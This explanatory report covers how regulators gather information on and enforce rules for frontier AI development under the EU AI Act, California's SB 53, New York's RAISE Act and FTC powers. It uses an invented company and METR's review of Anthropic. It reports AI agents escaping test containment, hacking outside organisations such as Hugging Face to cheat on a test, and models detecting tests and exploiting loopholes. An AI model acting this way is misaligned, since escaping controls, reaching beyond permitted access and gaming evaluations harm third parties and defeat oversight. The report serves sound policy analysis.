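# How regulators gather information and enforce rules on AI development under uncertainty

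## What must a regulator know before it can enforce a rule on AI development?

Governments regulate how companies build advanced AI as well as how people use it. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and include the models behind chatbots. In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most capable models. All three laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). These laws apply to AI developers, the companies that train AI models, and place the heaviest duties on frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable models.

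To enforce a rule on AI development, a regulator has to establish that a particular company broke it and then impose a consequence. Any step the regulator takes against that company is an enforcement action, whether a fine, an order or an information request (a formal demand for answers or documents). *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal for rules of this kind, states that "all administrative enforcement measures depend on adequate information." AI companies hold most of that information.

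### The stages of development and the traces they leave

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer makes a general-purpose model. The developer first collects and cleans a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from that data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model with selected examples and feedback, testing and refining it repeatedly until the results are satisfactory. The developer then adds the parts that make a usable product, such as a chat window and content filters, deploys the system, and keeps updating it.

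Pre-training leaves a large physical trace because the developer has to own the chips or rent them from a specialised provider. Some outsiders therefore know roughly how much computing power it has, but they cannot tell from this what the model can do. Testing leaves almost no trace unless the developer publishes results or brings in outside evaluators. Release leaves by far the most evidence. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists user reports, researchers' analyses, media coverage and competitors' scrutiny, all of which reach a regulator even if the company discloses nothing.

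Internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, comes between testing and release. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that build them, and some may never be released. Internal deployment produces none of the outside signals that a release does, and it often has no clear starting date. Kwon and Casper point out that a model can pass gradually from experiment to daily reliance, which makes it hard to apply any rule that takes effect on the day of deployment.

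### The kinds of rule

The lightest rules are duties to report, such as those in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), archived in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. It must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the Office confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

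Other rules require developers to assess and reduce risk. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The developer largely decides what goes into the framework, including which safeguards each level of danger requires, so a regulator enforcing this duty is checking the company against its own document.

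Thresholds determine which models and companies a law covers. Most use training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and imposes its heavier duties only on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that models above this threshold have "high impact capabilities", and the Commission can also designate models on other grounds.

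Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for danger because it is known early. As *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains, regulating by capability would be more direct, but people often learn what a system can do only after training or even after deployment, whereas a developer knows its compute budget in advance. The AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the EU's AI Office once a model meets the compute threshold or they learn that it will. *Recital 112*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text, justifies this rule on the grounds that training takes considerable planning and companies allocate computing power up front. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes the threshold as an initial one, to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and asks for capability tests alongside it. Any threshold will misclassify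 some models. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI laboratories, acknowledges that a low threshold disrupts safe work and a high one lets dangerous work through.

Limits and bans are the strictest rules. Anderljung and colleagues discuss licences, which a developer would need before releasing a frontier model and perhaps before training one, much as drug makers need approval before they sell a drug. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would prohibit the deployment of models whose developers have not complied with its evaluation programme. According to Moses (2026), *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, no current California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. To enforce such a standard, a regulator would have to judge the model itself, which is more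 demanding than enforcing a reporting duty, where it only has to judge whether a document arrived and whether its contents are true.

### The steps of enforcement

Whatever the rule, a regulator has to answer the same questions in roughly the same order. SB 53 shows what each one involves.

| Step | Fact the regulator needs | Under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered? | Which companies have trained a large enough model | Over 10^26 operations; over $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties |
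| Does the rule apply? | Whether the company has done the thing that triggers the duty | "Deploy" means giving a third party access; some internal duties refer to "extensive" use |
| What was done? | What the company tested, found, changed and reported | Published frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal-use assessments |
| Can it be proved? | Evidence that will stand up in court | Only the Attorney General can bring the case |
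| What penalty follows? | How serious the violation was | Up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity |

Alder, an invented company, has $600 million in annual revenue. It sells a modest chatbot. It has also trained a far stronger model that only its own engineers use, for writing code and planning experiments.

California may know Alder's revenue, but it has no independent way to learn how much compute went into a model that Alder has never announced. SB 53 has no registration requirement. Kwon and Casper describe the resulting circular problem, in which a regulator needs facts such as training compute and deployment status to establish jurisdiction but cannot compel a company to provide them until it has jurisdiction. New York's law partly addresses this problem by requiring large frontier developers to register with the state, but the register includes only the developers' names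 and omits the models they run in-house.

Suppose Alder admits that its model is over the threshold. It has not given any third party access to the model, so under the law it has not deployed it and does not have to publish a report on it. Alder's framework must still cover how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally". But the statute does not define "extensively", so Alder can argue that a trial with forty engineers does not count, and the state cannot point to any text that says otherwise.

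If Alder concedes this point too, the state receives summaries of its risk assessments without the test data behind them. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day through February. By March its capabilities may be substantially different, although no single change was large enough to require disclosure under the company's own criteria. The state's summary would then be accurate only for the January version.

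Proving a violation is harder still, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but excuses those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The Attorney General would need records of what Alder's staff knew and when. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, which nobody outside Alder can gauge without the same records. Even the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of Alder's yearly revenue.

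Good information at one step does not make up for a gap at another. An employee on Alder's risk team might use the law's whistleblower protections to give the Attorney General every test log. The state would then know what Alder did, but a case that rested on extensive internal use would still fail if a court accepted Alder's reading of "extensively". The proposed federal ban would not help, because it applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody. The bill would separately require Alder to hand over code and model weights on request, but officials have to know about a model before they can ask for it. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could breach this duty for years, and that only a whistleblower or an eventual release would reveal the breach.

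### Three uncertainties

In Alder's case, the regulator is uncertain about what the company did, how dangerous its model is, and what the law covers. More information from the company reliably reduces only the first uncertainty.

Alder knows what it did, and the regulator needs to know but doesn't. Economists call this gap an information asymmetry. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the missing facts into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Laws have narrowed this gap in other industries. Kwon and Casper mention the US nuclear regulator, whose on-site inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data, and the drug regulator, which receives trial protocols and results before and during testing.

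Alder itself may not know how dangerous the model is, in which case a regulator with a copy of every file at Alder would not know either. Anderljung and colleagues argued in 2023 that dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably, that nobody can test a general-purpose model on every possible task, and that users keep finding abilities its developer missed. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testing before deployment could miss a dangerous capability. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues write that lawmakers facing this uncertainty risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 is partly an attempt to produce the missing evidence. It relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to assess their own models and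 disclose what they find.

Even when everyone agrees on the facts, it can be unclear what the law covers. Pistillo writes that whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a developer uses only in-house "remains an open question". The Act applies to companies that put AI systems into service in the Union, and its definition of that phrase includes supply "for own use", which suggests that in-house models are covered. But the Act exempts systems that serve solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing done before a system enters service. Pistillo thinks internal use could well bring a system under the Act unless scientific research is its only purpose, though the courts may disagree.

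California had the same kind of problem in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. No inspection could have changed the state's answer, because the law did not cover the incident. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that by August OpenAI was asking California to strengthen the law.

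However, lawmakers can draft rules in ways that make the facts easier to find. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for definitions that people outside a company can verify.

### Inspection and deterrence

An inspection is any check, by a regulator or on its behalf, of whether a company complies. Audits, tests of models and visits to a company's premises all count. A false positive is a reported violation that did not happen, and a false negative is a real violation that the inspection misses. Because inspections can miss violations, the detection probability, which is the chance that the regulator finds a violation that has taken place, depends on their quality as well as their number. An auditor who visits Alder every month but examines only the chatbot is no more likely to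 find a violation involving the in-house model than one who never visits.

A regulator's ability to detect violations matters even for companies it never inspects, because companies comply when they expect that they would otherwise be caught and penalised. This deterrent effect is partly why Anderljung and colleagues recommend announcing penalties publicly, since each announcement warns other companies. A company weighs what it would gain from a violation against the size of the penalty and its own estimate of the chance of being caught, which may be well above or below the actual chance. Companies also comply to protect their reputations and avoid harm, so good behaviour alone does not show that enforcement works.

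A company that does feel the threat may evade the rule instead of complying. Evasion means changing behaviour in a way that lowers the chance of detection or penalty while continuing the conduct the rule targets. It can be hard to recognise. Alder might keep its best model in-house because the model is worth more there than on the market, or because release would bring duties it wants to avoid, and the two cases look the same from outside the company.

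## What can governments see inside AI companies today?

Alder is an invented company, but real developers also run their strongest models in-house, and governments learn about those models mainly from what the developers report. Kwon and Casper compared how four sets of rules dealt with internal deployment as of January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its Code of Practice (guidance on how companies can meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models), California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act), and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

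A model inside a company can be riskier than the version customers use. Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for their own research. Developers may also let an internal model read the company's code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. An employee with the right permissions can rewrite the model's instructions. Test results for the public version may therefore not hold for the internal one.

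### Three gaps in four sets of rules

Kwon and Casper find the same three gaps in all four frameworks. It is unclear how far the rules cover internal use, the rules assess models at fixed points although the models keep changing, and regulators cannot find out for themselves what exists.

| Rules | Do they cover in-house models? | When must the developer reassess? | What does the government receive? |
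|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably, with an exemption for systems that serve only scientific research | When capabilities change materially, in the developer's judgement | A high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, but one trigger is "extensive" use, which neither law defines | Summaries every three months, plus updates under the developer's own criteria | Confidential summaries and incident reports |
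| Federal bill | Developers must take part in evaluations, but the ban applies only to models that leave the company | Before deployment, which the bill assumes is a single event | Code, training data and model weights, on request |

The gap in coverage allowed Alder to argue that a trial with forty engineers was not "extensive" use. Under the European rules, a developer could make a similar argument about how strict its safeguards must be. The Code lets developers define their own risk tiers and decide how much risk is acceptable, so a developer could class its own offices as a low-risk setting that needs fewer safeguards.

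Fixed assessments suit products that stay the same for a while. Customers push developers towards stable versions because their own software has to keep working with the model. Developers don't face that pressure with models they use in-house. Staff can retrain a model on the company's own code, connect it to other models, or split it into several variants that develop separately. An assessment of the original may then not describe any of the variants accurately.

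Without independent information, regulators face the circular problem that Alder's case illustrated. A regulator needs information to establish its authority, but it can't demand that information without authority. Regulators would still face this problem under the federal bill, even though it would give officials the strongest powers of the four, including access to the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

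Regulators can identify AI companies more easily than they can identify the models those companies have built. Few developers can afford to train frontier models, so an official in California could probably list most of the companies that SB 53 covers. But that list would not reveal a model that its developer has never mentioned. According to Kwon and Casper, what is missing is a requirement that developers declare internal systems above some level of capability, so that regulators know what to ask about.

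They describe several other ways to close the gaps but don't choose between them. A law could apply to any model that does work the company relies on or that has access to sensitive infrastructure. This would cover the right cases, but regulators would depend on the company's own description of how it uses the model. A law could also apply once a model has used a set amount of computing power in operation. Regulators could verify that more easily, but the law might cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Continuous records of changes and tests would suit models that change daily, if the regulator has staff who can interpret the records.

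Kwon and Casper add that none of this works without credible penalties. They suggest fines scaled to revenue, limits on releasing products until internal systems comply, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent those systems. They also consider whistleblower protection essential, because regulators can't penalize violations that go undetected.

### What California and New York require

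SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The two laws share much of their wording. They differ mainly in how fast developers must report incidents, whether developers must register, and whether employees get protection.

| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Register as a large frontier developer | No duty | File with an office in the Department of Financial Services before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state; renew every two years |
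| Report a critical safety incident | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | To the state within 72 hours |
| Report an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summarise assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months by default, in confidence | Every three months, in confidence |
| Publish a safety framework | Review it yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | The same |
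| Let employees raise concerns anonymously | Yes, with monthly updates on the company's investigation | No duty |

New York gives developers a fifth as much time as California does to report an incident. This could matter if a developer changes its model every day, because the version involved may no longer be in use after two weeks. Both laws require developers to disclose whether the incident involved internal use, so a state could first learn of a model from an incident report.

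But an incident report covers only a failure. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators also need to know what normal operation looks like to recognise a worrying change. The summaries come closer to showing this, since companies submit them whether or not anything has happened, but, as in Alder's case, they don't include the underlying data. Officials may pass the reports on to other parts of government, which in California include the legislature, the governor and federal agencies. Neither law gives any of these recipients a way to check a summary against the company's records.

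The RAISE Act also applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A developer with no presence there could run a model in-house without being subject to the law, although most large developers would presumably want to sell their released models in the state.

Both laws have faced federal attempts to override them. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute, and California was still applying SB 53's definitions in July 2026, when it decided that the Hugging Face hack did not have to be reported. But a federal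 statute or a successful lawsuit could remove the reporting duties.

### The Federal Trade Commission's older powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has investigated AI companies with powers that predate the technology. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency, which had begun its inquiry that summer, reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Axios also reported that people at other AI companies had received such demands.

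The FTC is relying on its general authority over unfair or deceptive business practices. That authority does not depend on how much compute a developer used or whether it has released a particular model, so the FTC largely avoids the circular problem. A company that sells a chatbot to the public is already subject to that authority, and officials can demand documents before they know which models exist. They also get more information than a state agency does under SB 53, because they can subpoena original records and ask witnesses follow-up questions, while the state agency receives a summary containing only what the company decided to write.

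However, consumer protection law is a poor fit for many of the risks that SB 53 addresses. If Alder had promised customers that it tests every model before anyone uses it, and then skipped the tests on its in-house model, the FTC might have a case for deception. If Alder had made no such promise, the agency would have much less basis for a case, even if the model were just as dangerous.

An investigation also needs something to prompt it and covers particular companies at particular times, so it cannot replace regular reports from every developer. It can be expensive for the company too. Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

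### What METR learned inside Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an outside nonprofit that tests frontier models, much more access than SB 53 or the RAISE Act requires. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic is improving its models faster than before and how much of the change comes from AI assisting with the research. Both questions matter for oversight because a developer that speeds up its own research may have much stronger models in-house than outsiders expect.

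METR did its earlier 2026 work for Anthropic on narrower terms. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The section cited a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could also test the model for ten business days. Anthropic could edit the published summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed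 that review but redacted nothing.

The autumn assessment went further. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29, and held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic provided data on each stage of training, training compute, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to a METR list quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR also learned when each model became available to most employees, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Those dates let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as those it sold.

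Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between improving capabilities and working on safety before METR had reached a conclusion.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is a version of an index designed by the research group Epoch AI, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

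That interval reflects uncertainty about each model's score but not about how to do the analysis. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, making the later increase look larger than it was.

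The internal data, which include unreleased models, are hard to explain as a single jump with the arrival of Claude Mythos followed by progress at the old rate. Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could still explain the figures that way. A regulator who relied on public launches could therefore have missed the acceleration, or concluded that it was already over.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. This is a problem for laws that use compute to decide which models to cover, because a regulator tracking compute would not have seen the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It was much less sure of this, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on it either. One researcher told METR that colleagues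 now tried far more ideas because AI made experiments quicker to set up, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Staff disagreed despite having full access, so giving regulators more access would not settle the question. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

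Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment, but METR kept the right to disclose that material had been removed and to say whether the findings depended on it. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement from better methods rather than more compute), details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR said readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

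Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers go faster. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. Publishing a method for speeding up AI research could spread the acceleration that METR was investigating, but that risk is not a reason to stop a government agency from seeing the evidence in confidence. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should see the full report and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

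METR also depended on Anthropic's goodwill, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. A regulator with legal powers could obtain the same data without an invitation, but it would still need staff who could interpret it.

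### The public and private risk reports

METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, as quoted by Brinsa, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

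The Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, the point at which Anthropic's policy calls for more caution.

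The public version could give the wrong impression even if every sentence in it was true. It is far from clear that such a small difference would breach SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements. An official who had only the public version would have had no reason to question it. The summaries that SB 53 requires might not have helped much either, since the developer decides how to condense an uncertain estimate into a sentence.

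### What developers could disclose about internal models

In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a list of what developers should disclose about the models they use in-house. The list covers any model a developer uses for tasks that shape its own research or infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data or evaluating other models, even if customers can use it too. Kwon and Casper's definition covers only systems that stay entirely inside the company. The broader definition would prevent a developer from ending its disclosure duties by releasing a weaker version of the same model.

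On capabilities, developers would explain how each internal model relates to their public ones and give its scores on a few benchmarks relevant to AI research. They would also disclose what share of the computing power they use to run models in-house goes to these internal models. On usage, they would report what tasks the models do, how long the models work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

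The safety proposals cover monitoring, other safeguards, and whether the developer has tested a model's ability to consistently fool its monitors. The governance proposals cover which uses the developer prohibits, roughly how many employees have access, and what the developer plans to do if a model behaves in a worrying way. If Alder had answered these questions, California would have had most of the information it lacked, namely that the model existed and what the forty engineers were doing with it.

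Companies have several reasons to withhold such facts:

- **Trade secrets.** The division of compute can reveal research strategy, and news of a large training run could reach competitors long before release. Details of usage could show them where in the training process AI is most valuable.
- **Security.** A description of safeguards could help attackers get around them. It could also help a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend, to avoid the monitoring. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise gives misuse and commercial sensitivity as its reasons for not publishing everything relevant to its safety work.
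- **Competitive pressure.** If one company reveals that it has moved much of its compute to internal research, others may feel they have to do the same.
- **Reputation.** A developer that admits its models work for days with little human review may attract criticism or the attention of regulators.

To address most of these concerns, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving the public high-level summaries, some after a short delay, and giving regulators and trusted outside evaluators the details in confidence. To limit the work, developers could report benchmark scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Secrets shared in confidence can still leak through a security breach or through laws that open government records to the public. But Kwon and Casper note that regulators in other high-stakes fields verify what companies do while protecting their secrets.

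Anthropic's arrangement with METR came close to this model, with mixed results. METR saw confidential evidence, published its main conclusions, and caught a misleading public summary. But the check that Anthropic dropped was on how it divided its compute, which is close to one of the facts that Charnock and colleagues most want outsiders to see. They propose that companies share compute figures in confidence when a public summary would reveal too much, but a company in a voluntary arrangement can still refuse.

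Confidentiality does least to address developers' concerns about their reputation. Charnock and colleagues concede that a private report can spare a developer public embarrassment but can still alarm the regulator. They argue that disclosure is still in the developer's interest, because it can help fix a problem before it causes an incident or an enforcement action. That argument is strongest when the developer expects someone to discover the problem anyway, but a developer may reasonably expect nobody to discover a problem with a model that leaves no trace outside the company.

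## What did the EU's first demands for information from AI companies show?

On August 24, 2026, the European Commission sent its first formal demands for information under the AI Act. Its AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, made the demands three weeks after gaining the power to do so. Before it had that power, the office depended on developers' cooperation, much as METR did at Anthropic. That summer, models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The Commission soon had to defend its view that the Act can apply to a model under test.

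### Two companies' break-ins during testing

In July, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on its models in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two models, including the company's flagship, Sol, escaped through a previously unknown flaw in another supplier's software. They then broke into the systems behind Hugging Face's live service to cheat on the test. OpenAI later disclosed that more than 700 agents had escaped its controls and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories, according to *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026).

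According to Faisal, Anthropic discovered its own incidents by reviewing 141,006 past test runs. It found three escapes, in which models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with an outside partner involved in the tests had left the models connected to the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23 and told the partner and the affected organisations on July 27.

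Regulators are more likely to learn of a break-in than of most events inside a developer, because the victim has evidence of it. Even so, the Commission relied mainly on developers to report. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It did not notify the EU two months earlier, when its models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required, according to Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

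Other developers have had similar problems. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares reports that the model found information online and guessed login details, treating these systems as part of the exercise.

### The powers that took effect on August 2

Article 91 of the AI Act allows the Commission to demand information and documents from developers of general-purpose models, who are legally required to answer. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine if it fails to answer that one.

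Article 92 allows the European Commission to conduct its own evaluation of a model. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure, including the technical means of access to a model, the choice of independent experts, and a company's access to the Commission's file. The regulation took effect on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which reproduces it.

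According to the law firm CMS, the forms of access in the draft regulation ranged from an API (the interface through which other software sends requests to a model) to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The type of access the Commission obtains largely determines what an evaluator can learn. An evaluator can use an API to test how a model responds, and could use the weights to study versions without the usual safeguards as well. Neither would be enough to establish whether a test environment can contain a model, because that depends on the computers and networks around it.

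Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For Alder, with $600 million in revenue, the maximum would be at least $18 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

The Commission can also order a company to reduce a risk. On September 11, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Regnier told developers to "get their house in order". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to publicly mention a recall in connection with particular incidents.

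But a recall may do little about a problem in how a company tests its models. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. Pandit suggested that regulators spell out which safeguards they could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem.

For models already on the market before August 2025, the powers apply fully only from August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

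### The August requests

The requests were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which include assessing and reducing those risks.

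More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, Borak reported that week in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Not all of them were asked about safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received safety questions, but she did not name them. In October she confirmed in an interview that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

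Virkkunen described the topics in August and again in two October speeches. On October 9, she told the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of outside advisers, that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her as saying in Dublin on October 14 that the AI Office "has started enforcing these rules".

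| Topic | What the Commission wanted to know | What an outsider could already see |
|---|---|---|
| Security | How developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, and whether a model can escape its environment | Very little until something goes wrong |
| Outside evaluation | How much access evaluators get, and what developers do with outside safety recommendations | Published evaluations, but seldom what the developer refused |
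| Monitoring after release | How developers watch the use of their released models | Some misuse, but not how the developer detects it |
| Copyright | How developers comply with EU copyright rules, including the duty to summarise their training data | Whether a developer has published a summary |

The copyright questions were the easiest to target because anyone can check whether a developer has published a summary of its training content. The Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to publish a sufficiently detailed one, according to the Commission's notice in 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Euractiv had found that many developers published only sketchy information or none. The Commission wrote to those that had not published a summary or had ignored its informal questions about copyright. It could therefore start with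 a likely violation, whereas on security it first had to ask what developers were doing.

Accounts differ on when the requests were sent. Faisal says they went to OpenAI and Anthropic on October 14, the day of Virkkunen's Dublin speech, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) also dates them to October. But Mätzler dates the first requests to August 24, and Euractiv reported on August 26 that the Commission had used its new powers that week. In her October speeches, Virkkunen described requests that the AI Office had already sent. The later date may refer to a second set of questions, specifically about the incidents.

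OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily given the AI Office documents about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the office judged these documents insufficient before it sent its requests, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) repeats Euronews' findings at length. The documents may have fallen short because the companies were still finding out what had happened. Faisal reports that by October 1 OpenAI had warned over 100 organisations about possible intrusions by its agents, which an account from July could hardly have covered in full.

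A legal duty to answer would not have solved this problem by itself. If OpenAI did not know in July how many organisations its agents had reached, it could not have told the AI Office. A formal request can make a company search its records, as Anthropic did when it reviewed its test runs, but the quality of the answer still depends on how complete the records are and how well the company searches them.

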